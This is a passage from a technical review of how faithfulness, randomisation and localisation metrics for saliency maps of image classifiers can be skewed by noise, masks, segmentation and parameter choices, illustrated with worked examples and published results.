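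Two noisy patches can still correlate by chance. With patches of 7 × 7 pixels, the correlation would typically be about 0.14, positive or negative, but these values nearly cancel out over a whole image. The noise also has to be new each time, because a fixed noisy picture would have an SSIM of 1 with itself.

The constants also work against clean maps. Where both maps are blank, both factors are 1, so the blank area counts as perfect agreement. Very faint noise is affected in a similar way, and at a standard deviation of 0.01 the limit rises from 0.011 to 0.82. Strong noise covers the whole map, so there are no blank areas to count as agreement.

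Other similarity measures have the same problem. The rank correlation of two unrelated maps is about zero, which also counts as a very good result on the test. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference, after scaling each map so that its average squared score was 1. On this measure, identical maps differ by 0 and unrelated maps with an average score of zero differ by 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, a result that would be suspect if their maps were mostly noise.

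The gradient of a deep network can look a lot like noise. ReLU units switch on and off as the input changes, and each switch changes the slope abruptly, so the gradients at two nearly identical inputs can be almost unrelated. Researchers call this gradient shattering. The paper argues that gradient shattering explains why gradient methods do so well on the randomisation test, and that an evaluator cannot separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the explanation.

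The gradient is deterministic, so it gives the same map every time for the same model and input, and each score is the exact slope at that point. Someone who wants to know the slopes may have good reason to accept a messy map. But this doesn't justify the ranking, since an evaluator still can't tell from a low SSIM whether the map changed because it contains precise information about the weights or because it was noisy to begin with.

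### Why a faithful explanation may hardly change

In a cascade that starts from the output, the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. The partly randomised network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part.

If φ ignores a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g does. A faithful explanation should therefore give the pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Suppose the lower layers ignore 60% of the pixels, and the scores of the other pixels are positive and change completely. The formula used for black pixels in MNIST still gives a rank correlation of about 0.92. An explanation could get a much lower correlation by giving random scores to the ignored pixels, but it would be less faithful. If the scores of the other pixels were instead negative as often as positive, the correlation would fall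 to about zero, so this problem mainly affects absolute scores.

Binder and colleagues illustrated the effect with a VGG-16 network. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times, and explained the results with LRP. In a photograph of a person holding a fish, the outline of the fish stayed relevant. The surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant, and these areas already had little relevance for the activations at layer 12. Binder and colleagues show only three images, so the experiment doesn't measure how common the effect is.

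#### Skip connections

ResNets have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. Randomising the layer doesn't change the copied input. For example, let f = (3a + b) + w(a − b), where the first bracket comes through the skip connection and w is the weight that the evaluator randomises. If w changes from 0.5 to −0.4, the slope scores for a and b change from (3.5, 0.5) to (2.6, 1.4). Both sets of scores rank a above b, and each is correct for its model.

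The researchers found the same pattern when they randomised one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34. The network's raw scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, and the LRP map hardly changed. When they split the map in two, the part that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the weaker part that came through the randomised weights changed a lot.

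This argument is most relevant to independent randomisation. The usual cascade randomises the classification layer first, which immediately scrambles the class scores and so changes the output, even though the skip connections still carry features through the network.

#### Strong activations

Theorem 2 does not depend on skip connections. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of non-negative signals, and every signal in the strong group is at least K times as large as every signal in the weak group. The evaluator then replaces the neuron's weights with random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

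1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K / √(n_weak / n_strong)),

where n is the number of signals in each group. This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, the distribution of the ratio between two random totals of this kind. The theorem states it as an exact probability, but the proof only establishes an upper limit.

With K = 5 and groups of equal size, the limit is about 0.063, so strong signals usually remain the most important ones even though the weights are new. The limit is higher when there are many more weak signals than strong ones. If the weak group is the bottom half of a layer's activations and the strong group is the top 5%, the weak group is ten times larger and the limit for K = 5 rises to about 0.18.

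Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three networks and found them generally low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero, which makes K very large for the weakest signals.

They prove that several methods, including Shapley values and the gradient multiplied by the input, give larger scores to inputs that make larger positive contributions to a neuron. Regions with strong activations will therefore tend to dominate the map both before and after randomisation. The proof covers only one neuron, and the evidence for whole networks comes from example maps.

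The proof also doesn't cover the plain gradient. At a single neuron, the gradient depends on an input's weight, not its strength, so new weights can change the gradient's scores completely. Some of its advantage on the test may therefore come from real sensitivity to the weights, not only from noise.

### What a yes-or-no verdict can show

Binder and colleagues conclude in the published version of their paper that evaluators should use the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects an explanation, not to compare methods. This leaves intact the basic claim of Adebayo and colleagues that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour, and that a good explanation should then change too. An edge detector, for instance, still fails the randomisation test because its output does not depend on the model's parameters.

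Little of the original ranking remains. If one method has an SSIM of 0.2 and another has 0.4, the second may depend less on the model, have less noise, or correctly show what the two networks still share. Yet Wang and colleagues repeat the older verdict in their 2024 review, where they still list Guided Backpropagation among the methods that are independent of the model's parameters.

A yes-or-no test also needs a rule for what counts as a pass. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) passed every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, because every map changed to some degree. Random noise redrawn for each map also passes under this rule. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that an explanation ignores the weights, but passing it is weak evidence that the explanation depends on them.

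For methods that use random samples, the evaluator could add a simple control by explaining the same trained model twice with different samples. If these two maps differ as much as the maps for the trained and randomised models do, the second difference is not evidence that the method is sensitive to the weights. This control would not catch a shattered gradient, which is the same every time.

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, or removing the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections. They note that both changes would have to be tailored to each network, so the test would no longer work the same way for every model. They also suggest starting the randomisation at the input, which destroys the strong activations that Theorem 2 relies on.

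Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders of randomisation on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In either order, the networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first layer was randomised. Yet every explanation method scored better when randomisation started at the input, and the differences between methods shrank. Explanations from Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had barely changed when randomisation started at the output, changed much more. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Someone could therefore make a method look more sensitive to the model by starting at the input, though this might not improve its ranking.

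### How a method author could use noise

Nobody appears to have published a case of an author adding noise to pass a randomisation test. In the CVPR version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn only that tuning a method's parameters on the test could lead to noisier explanations. Claims about what a deliberate attempt could gain are inferred from the formulas.

Suppose a method's maps for the trained and the randomised model have a correlation of 0.8. Adding fresh noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, lowers the correlation to 0.4. Noise with four times the variance of the map lowers it to 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. When the average scores are near zero, the SSIM falls by about the same proportion. The noise adds no information about the model and probably makes the explanation less useful.

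This much noise would also scramble the order of the pixels, so a deletion curve would usually reveal the damage. The author can lower the rank correlation more subtly. Suppose an edge detector gives 80% of the pixels a score of zero, and the author adds tiny random numbers to those zeros, all smaller than any of the other scores. The top 20% of the pixels stay in the same order and the map looks the same to a viewer, but the other pixels are now ranked at random. The rank correlation falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

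That is just below the 0.5 that Jeanneret and colleagues accepted, so the edge detector would meet their standard without using the model. The trick barely worsens a deletion curve, since the zeros had no meaningful order. It has little effect on SSIM because the noise is faint.

### Averaging the noise away

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. The smooth MPRT (sMPRT) reduces noise in the explanations before comparing them:

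1. Make N copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
2. Explain all the copies with the trained model and average the maps.
3. Explain the same copies with the randomised model and average those maps.
4. Compare the two average maps, for example with SSIM.

In symbols, where Φ is the explanation method, f the trained model and f̂ the randomised one:

sMPRT = similarity(mean of Φ(xᵢ, f), mean of Φ(xᵢ, f̂))

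They tried N = 1, 20, 50 and 300, and recommend 50 because the results changed little with more copies. With 50 copies, the gradient methods had a much higher SSIM than before, which counts as worse on this test, while Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. This supports the claim that noise had been helping the gradient methods.

Yet after averaging over 50 copies, the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise were the main cause of these differences, averaging should have reduced them by more than about a tenth. Either the differences have another main cause, or the averaging leaves much of the noise in place.

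The sMPRT works well against the first trick above. With noise of four times the map's variance, the correlation was 0.16. Averaging 50 independent draws divides the noise variance by 50, which raises the correlation to 0.8 / 1.08, or about 0.74. The evaluator can then see that most of the map survived randomisation.

Averaging maps over several copies of the input does not stop pure noise from passing the randomisation test. The average of 50 maps of random numbers centred on zero is fainter than a single map, but two such averages are still unrelated, so their similarity is close to zero once they are rescaled. An author could also generate the noise from the model's own weights, so that it is the same for every copy of the input but different for every model. Averaging would then remove none of it, and explaining the same model twice would not reveal it either.

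The evaluator also chooses the number of copies and the strength of the noise. The paper gives the noise's standard deviation as 0.2 divided by the range of the input, but the SmoothGrad rule it follows sets the noise as a fraction of the range, so it should be 0.2 multiplied by the range. If the pixel values span 5 units, dividing gives 0.04 and multiplying gives 1. Anyone repeating the test would need to check the code to know which one the researchers used.

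Hedström and colleagues list other drawbacks. The test takes more computation than the original and gives little extra information about methods such as SmoothGrad, which already average over noisy copies. If a method's explanations are noisy in practice, removing the noise before grading them may also misrepresent what users will see.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The efficient MPRT (eMPRT) does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. The evaluator explains the trained model, randomises all its weights at once, explains it again, and calculates how much more complex the explanation has become:

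eMPRT = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomisation, and ξ measures complexity. To calculate ξ, the evaluator sorts the attribution scores into B bins and takes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. A positive eMPRT is good. The reasoning is that a random network is less certain about its predictions, so a faithful explanation of it should have less structure.

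This removes several choices that affect the original test. There is no layer order to choose, the histogram adapts to the scale of each map, and the method needs only two explanations per image. Random noise also loses its advantage, because two maps of random numbers have about the same entropy, so the score is close to zero, the neutral value.

But the histogram does not record where the pixels are. The table shows a four-pixel map for a trained model and two possible maps after randomisation. The evaluator uses four equal bins from 0 to 1.

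| Map | Scores | Entropy | Rank correlation with the trained map | eMPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.56 | | |
| Important pixel moves | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Important pixel stays | (0, 0.3, 0.6, 1) | 1.39 | 0.77 | 1.47 |

In the second row, the explanation points to a different pixel. The original test would count this as a clear change, but the eMPRT counts it as no change. In the third row, the same pixel is still the most important, so the original test would count little change. The eMPRT is high, however, because the other scores are more spread out.

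The eMPRT score also depends on the number of bins. In the third row, it falls from 1.47 to 0.23 with two bins instead of four. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 bins by experiment. They found that two standard statistical rules for choosing the number gave inconsistent results, so the evaluator has to use judgement.

The assumption behind the metric is also questionable. If randomisation changes f = 3a + b to f = −2a + 0.5b, the slope scores are correct in both cases. But each map has two different scores and therefore the same entropy, so the eMPRT is zero even though the explanation followed the model perfectly. Someone could also design an explanation to suit the metric, such as an edge detector that adds noise whenever the model's output is uncertain. Its maps would look simple for a confident trained network and complex for a random one, so it would score well without using anything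 from inside the model.

### How well the repairs worked

Hedström and colleagues tested ten explanation methods and a random one with the eMPRT. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and small LeNet networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. No method was consistently best. The rankings were very different from those of the original test, and Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad.

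The random explanation consistently ranked lower under the eMPRT than under the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below it by a small margin. This can happen because noise gets a score near zero, while a method whose maps become simpler after randomisation gets a negative score.

They then measured the three tests' reliability with the meta-evaluation procedure that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues proposed in 2023. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a minor disturbance to the input or model, and clearly different ones after a severe disturbance. A perfect result is 1. The averages below combine their 16 published results, which cover four sets of explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset.

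| Test | Average reliability | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT | 0.61 | 0 |
| sMPRT | 0.62 | 7 |
| eMPRT | 0.65 | 9 |

In each of the 16 cases, one of the repaired tests, the eMPRT or the sMPRT, ranked first, but the gains were small. The original test beat the eMPRT in four cases and the sMPRT in a different four, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. Even a large gain would show only that a metric was more consistent, and a consistent metric could still miss a change that matters, as the four-pixel example shows.

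Later researchers have adopted the eMPRT, partly because it takes little compute. *REPEAT* (2024) uses it for this reason, but applies it to maps of how uncertain an explanation is about each pixel, which it was not designed for. The paper also uses entropy as a complexity metric. The eMPRT divides by the complexity of the original map, so a simple map may do well on both metrics partly for the same reason. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* uses the eMPRT as one of its two randomisation metrics for satellite and aerial images. Using the eMPRT in these ways does not test whether it works, and an independent comparison on models with known answers would be more informative.

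The original test is also still in use. Meijer and Bos reported low cumulative correlations for their method, but random noise would have given the same result, and noise is a realistic concern because the method uses random masks. However, when they shuffled only the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.92, which would be practically impossible if the maps were mostly noise. This high correlation is the worst-looking result for their method, but it is also the best evidence that noise didn't cause the low correlations elsewhere.

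## How segmentation masks and image regions affect scores

Some metrics depend on how someone has divided an image into regions. In a localisation metric, the region outlines an object and serves as the expected answer, so an explanation does well if its high scores fall inside. In some faithfulness metrics, the regions determine which pixels the evaluator removes together. Moving a boundary can change the result in both cases.

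### Scoring a map against a mask

A segmentation mask marks exactly which pixels belong to an object. A bounding box marks the object more loosely, with the smallest rectangle that contains it. Three common metrics compare an attribution map with either a mask or a box.

- In the pointing game, the evaluator finds the highest-scoring pixel in each map and counts a hit if it lies in the marked region. The score is the share of hits.
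- Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum of all the scores.
- For relevance rank accuracy, the evaluator counts the pixels in the mask, K, takes the K highest-scoring pixels in the map, and calculates what share of them lie in the mask.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game and their own explanation method in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The other two metrics come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020).

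A map can score well without containing any information about the model. If an object fills 60% of the image, a map that gives every pixel the same relevance has a relevance mass accuracy of 0.6. Readers can't interpret a score of 0.6 unless they know how large the objects were.

A larger mask also makes the test easier. If the object fills 40% of the image and its bounding box fills 60%, replacing the mask with the box raises the uniform map's score from 0.4 to 0.6. For maps without negative scores, this change cannot lower relevance mass accuracy, because the extra pixels can only add to the sum inside the region and the total stays the same. The larger region also cannot turn a hit into a miss in the pointing game.

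Rank accuracy can fall when a bounding box replaces an exact mask, because K, the number of top-scoring pixels considered, grows with the mask. If an object has two pixels and they have the two highest scores, rank accuracy with the exact mask is 1. If the object's box has four pixels, but the pixels with the third- and fourth-highest scores lie outside it, rank accuracy with the box is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues used bounding boxes for the PASCAL VOC photographs and segmentation masks for the COCO photographs. Both are standard annotations, but boxes make hits easier because they can include background around the object.

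### Objects in the middle of the picture

People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a dot in the centre of every image does well in the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues included such a dot as a baseline. A method author could raise a hit rate by lowering the scores near the edges of every map, without knowing anything about the model.

One remedy is to use harder images. *There and Back Again* (2020) reports pointing game results for all the test images and for a "difficult" subset defined by Zhang and colleagues. In this subset, the marked area covers less than 25% of the image and at least one object of another class is present. Reporting only the full set would be normal practice, but it would give a greater advantage to maps that highlight the centre of the image.

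*There and Back Again* calculates the hit rate for each class and then averages over the classes. This can give a very different number from the overall hit rate. If the hit rate is 90% on 90 pictures of people and 50% on 10 pictures of sheep, the overall rate is 86% but the class average is 70%.

### When the model uses the background

A localisation metric measures faithfulness only if the model bases its prediction on the marked object. Suppose that in f = 3a + b, a describes the background of a picture and b describes the object. At a = 1 and b = 5, three explanations get these scores:

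| Explanation | Background, object | Relevance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | (3, 1) | 0.25 |
| Contribution, with a baseline of zero | (3, 5) | 0.625 |
| All credit to the object | (0, 8) | 1 |

The best-scoring explanation is the only one that is wrong about the model. It also satisfies completeness, because its attributions sum to the model's output of 8.

Real classifiers use backgrounds. Arras and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach or detected a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. People draw segmentation masks around what they would look at themselves, so localisation scores are closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that plausibility and faithfulness do not necessarily go together.

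### A benchmark with a controlled background

Arras and colleagues tried to solve this problem with CLEVR-XAI, a set of 10,000 computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple objects at random positions on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines which object matters, and the software that drew the scene supplies the exact mask. The background contains nothing that helps answer the question, and the random positions remove most of the advantage of pointing at the centre.

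The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or relating objects. Arras and colleagues trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They then tested ten explanation methods, plus Excitation Backprop, a version of LRP that they list separately.

The segmentation masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to determine an object's shape. The network may also need information from the other objects to find the tiny cyan sphere, in which case a faithful explanation would assign them some relevance.

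To check that the network looks at the target, the researchers repeated the test on questions about colour, which can be answered only from the target object. They took a rise of at most 0.02 in the scores of the three best methods as evidence that the network focuses on the target for every kind of question. But this reasoning is partly circular, because it relies on the explanation methods to validate the masks used to grade them. Recording the network's answers with the target hidden, and then with the other objects hidden, would have provided more independent evidence.

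The results contradict the original randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which failed that test, did fairly well here, while Grad-CAM, which passed, came last on mass accuracy. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction being explained. Grad-CAM's low score may also be partly due to its coarse maps, which spill over the edges of small objects. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on large objects.

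### Changing the mask, the images and the map

CLEVR-XAI also shows how much a localisation score depends on choices that aren't part of its formula. This table gives average scores for some of the methods on simple questions that the network answered correctly. "Large target" means that the mask had more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass: target object | Mass: large target only | Mass: all objects | Rank: target object | Rank: all objects |
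|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

LRP scores 0.14 higher than Integrated Gradients on mass accuracy when the mask covers only the target, but 0.01 lower when it covers every object. The large gap disappears because the wider mask cannot be used to tell whether an explanation picked out the right object. Widening the mask also raises SmoothGrad's mass accuracy and lowers its rank accuracy, as in the four-pixel example.

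Complex questions have no single correct mask. Arras and colleagues made three that depend on the question. The narrowest contains only objects that the question identifies uniquely, and the widest contains every object that any step of the reasoning selects. LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.15 with the narrowest mask and 0.04 with the widest. Both masks are defensible, so an author could report a large or small lead by choosing between them.

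Selecting images has a similar effect. Keeping only large targets raises the gradient's mass accuracy from 0.49 to 0.82 and moves it from well behind Integrated Gradients to slightly ahead. Larger masks are easier to hit by chance, but 1,000 pixels is at most about 6% of an image, so a uniform map would probably still score low. Arras and colleagues think large objects make the questions easier, partly because other objects are less likely to hide them. If so, the score depends on how hard the question is as well as how good the explanation is.

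Scores also depend on a less visible choice, which is how to turn an explanation into a single map. The network receives three colour values for every pixel, so most methods return three scores per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported whichever gave each method its best result on each metric. The combinations that squared the scores usually gave the best mass accuracy, because squaring gives the highest scores a larger share of the total. If an object pixel scores 3 and a background pixel scores 1, mass accuracy is 0.75. After squaring, the scores are 9 and 1, and mass accuracy is 0.9. Raising the original scores to the fourth power gives 0.99. Rank accuracy doesn't change, because the pixels stay in the same order.

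Arras and colleagues also tuned the methods' parameters on the same questions they used to report results. This mattered a lot for Integrated Gradients, whose mass accuracy was 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors had used. They chose from up to 80 versions of SmoothGrad, but only two of the plain gradient. They disclose all this, and say that a user would normally have no such metric to tune against. Samek had a stake in the comparison because he helped to invent LRP, the method that did best.

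Mass accuracy can reach 1 when a map covers only part of the object, but a rank accuracy of 1 requires the K highest-scoring pixels to fill the mask exactly. Their claim that neither metric requires a map to cover the whole object, since a network may rely on only part of it, is therefore true only of mass accuracy. Suppose a mask has 100 pixels, and a faithful map gives positive scores to 50 of them and zero to the rest of a large image. Its mass accuracy is 1, but its rank accuracy is about 0.5, because the evaluator has to fill the other 50 places with pixels that score zero, nearly all of them outside the mask.

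### Are localisation metrics harder to manipulate?

Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that localisation metrics are harder to manipulate than faithfulness metrics because they usually have one setting or none. They did not test this, but cite two papers for it, one of which is the CLEVR-XAI paper. On that paper's simple questions alone, an attacker could choose from two metrics, two masks, three selections of questions (all, high-confidence and large-target) and ten ways of combining the colours. This gives 120 versions, compared with 18 in Wickstrøm and colleagues' own attack on faithfulness metrics. All of these choices affect the score, though few appear as settings in the formula.

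Even so, their view has some support. In every comparison Arras and colleagues published, LRP came first or within 0.02 of first, whichever metric, mask or selection of questions they used. Most changes in the ranking were further down. Masks also usually come with a public dataset, so an author who redraws them has to explain why, whereas nobody expects an explanation for replacing pixels with noise instead of a blur. An author is more likely to go unchallenged for choosing a convenient dataset or subset than for redrawing the masks.

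Wickstrøm and colleagues plan to extend their work to randomisation and robustness metrics, which they say rely on "segmentation masks and noise perturbation methods, respectively". But the standard randomisation test compares two whole maps and uses no segmentation mask. The remark may be a slip, since localisation metrics rely mainly on masks.

Some versions of the randomisation test involve image regions. When Padmanabhan and colleagues judged maps by eye, they took a point off if the randomised detector's map highlighted only the object of interest. Yona and Greenfeld built images with the relevant object in a known place. An evaluator could also compare the maps only inside a chosen region. Sundararajan and Taly did something similar when they left out the black pixels of MNIST digits, and the correlation fell sharply. In principle, then, the choice of mask could strongly affect the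 result of a randomisation test.

### Removing whole regions

In an ordinary deletion test, the evaluator removes the highest-scoring pixels wherever they are. *IROF* (2020) proposes removing connected regions instead. The evaluator divides the image into segments, ranks them by the importance the explanation gives them, and replaces them one at a time with the average colour of the dataset. The score is the area over the output curve, so a higher score is better.

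The segments usually come from an algorithm such as SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. The evaluator chooses the algorithm and the approximate number of superpixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) used SLIC with about 100 superpixels. It also points out that a method may do well on ordinary deletion by finding the few pixels that affect the network most, but do worse on IROF because it misjudges the regions.

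Segment boundaries can determine which explanation scores higher, as an example with a strip of four pixels shows. Suppose the model's output starts at 10 and removing the pixels lowers it by 4, 0, 3 and 3, respectively. Explanation A scores the pixels (5, 1, 2, 2), and explanation B scores them (1, 0, 3, 3). The evaluator ranks the segments by average score, removes them in that order, and adds up the total drop from 10 measured after each removal.

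| Segments | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 31 | 29 | A |
| Pixel 1; pixels 2 and 3; pixel 4 | 21 | 19 | A |
| Pixels 1 and 2; pixels 3 and 4 | 14 | 16 | B |

A correctly ranks pixel 1 highest. But when pixels 1 and 2 form one segment, A ranks that segment too high, so the test removes it before the more important pair. An evaluator who preferred B could choose this segmentation and reasonably argue that regions matter more to people than single pixels.

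*Relational Local Explanations* (2022) introduces an explanation method and evaluates it with IROF instead of the usual single-pixel scores. It sensibly justifies this choice on the grounds that segments take account of the dependence between neighbouring pixels. Readers would still need results for other segmentations to know whether the ranking depends on the one used in the paper. The choice may also favour particular methods. LIME normally assigns its scores to superpixels, so an evaluator who uses the same superpixels in the metric tests LIME on the units it was designed to score.

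### How the shape of a removed region can reveal the class

Removing pixels produces unusual images, and a network's output on them may not mean much. Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to deal with this. The evaluator removes the top-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the explanation must have found the important pixels.

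Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this reasoning. For example, if a network's task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good explanation marks the object, so the evaluator replaces it with a flat grey patch. A new network trained on the altered images can still get every answer right by using the position of the patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

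They describe the effect with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the shape of the removed region, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left-hand side determines how accurate the new network can be. The evaluator wants to know the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the shape is known. In the left-or-right task the first term is 0, but the shape alone reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The third term is what the shape would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the grey patch is visible, this term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the evaluator could hide the patch completely, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

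Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the shapes of the removed regions. For one method, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

The leak can raise or lower a method's score, depending on the order in which the evaluator removes pixels. When the most important pixels go first, lower accuracy means a better score, so a mask shape that reveals the class hurts the method. The same shape helps when the least important pixels go first, because higher accuracy is then better. This fits the results for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, which ranked last of four Integrated Gradients variants in one order and first in the other. Someone promoting the method could report only the order in which it ranked first.

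### Hiding the removed region

Rong and colleagues propose Remove and Debias (ROAD), which makes the removed region harder to see. Each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise, instead of a fixed colour. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones have a weight of 1/12 each. When neighbours are missing too, the evaluator solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

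They ranked eight attribution methods with different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlations between the results.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
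| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Based on the last two rows, they dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. This also makes the test harder to manipulate, since an evaluator gains less by choosing the order of removal or whether to retrain.

However, agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, and the leak may not explain all of the improvement. A network that has not been retrained can't have learned what the shapes mean, but its two rankings also agreed much better when the new filling was used, probably just because the altered images looked more natural.

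The shape of the region still matters under ROAD. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says that ROAD's noisy filling prevents a network from inferring the class from the mask. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring an attribution map, or replacing each score with the highest score nearby, improved the ROAD result in most comparisons, even though these operations don't use the model and so can't add information about it.

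Blurring a map may improve its ROAD score because of how ROAD fills in removed pixels. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so if the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours restore most of what was lost. Blurring gathers a map's high scores into patches, and pixels in the middle of a removed patch have no original neighbours left. Removing the same number of pixels therefore destroys more of the picture. Blurring may also average out noise and show more accurately which area matters, but the ROAD score cannot separate this benefit from the effect of removing pixels in larger clumps.

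## Explanations and models built to score well on faithfulness tests

Blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAD score, even though the blur uses no information from the model. Anyone who knows how a faithfulness test removes features can also design the explanation, or even the model, to score well without changing the evaluation settings.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Many papers on image classifiers report two faithfulness scores from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced the explanation method of the same name. The scores are the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, which plot the class probability against the share of pixels changed. Both scores therefore lie between 0 and 1 and do not grow with the number of steps. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

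Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement, as comparison with hand-drawn boxes does. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can mislead a network. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. They used black for deletion because networks can often recognise an object despite small blurred patches. Both reasons are sensible, but the researchers were also promoting their own method, RISE. It came first on both scores for both networks they tested. On ResNet50, RISE had 0.727 for insertion and 0.108 for deletion, against 0.677 and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. RISE blacks out parts of an image and records the class probability, which is also what the deletion test does.

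*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that the deletion score is better for maps that pick out a small region sharply, while the insertion score is better for more spread-out maps because they bring in supporting detail. The paper's method divides the image into a grid, and with a finer grid its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 but its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. A researcher could therefore choose the grid size that improves whichever score they plan to emphasise.

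### SHAPE and its unreadable maps

Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, built an explanation method called SHAPE to challenge these two scores. Like RISE, it hides random parts of an image and records the model's output. RISE scores a pixel by the average output when the pixel is visible, while SHAPE scores it by the average fall in output when the pixel is hidden:

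SHAPE(λ) ≈ 1 / (N × P[M(λ) = 0]) × Σ [f(I) − f(I ⊙ Mᵢ)] × (1 − Mᵢ(λ))

Here λ is a pixel, I is the image, f is the class probability, and Mᵢ is one of N random masks, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one. I ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image. Chowdhury and colleagues used 6,000 masks. They made each one by giving every cell in a 7 × 7 grid a 10% chance of staying visible, then smoothly enlarging the grid to the size of the image. A typical mask therefore hid about 90% of the image.

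They compared SHAPE with RISE, Grad-CAM and a variant called Grad-CAM++ on images sampled from ImageNet:

| Network and score | SHAPE | RISE | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.684 | 0.712 |
| ResNet101, insertion | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.687 | 0.701 |
| VGG16, insertion | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.223 | 0.209 |
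| ResNet101, deletion | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| VGG16, deletion | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.134 |

SHAPE beat both versions of Grad-CAM on every network. It did much better than RISE on ResNet101 but slightly worse on VGG16. The paper gives neither error bars nor the number of images, so gaps as small as 0.002 mean little.

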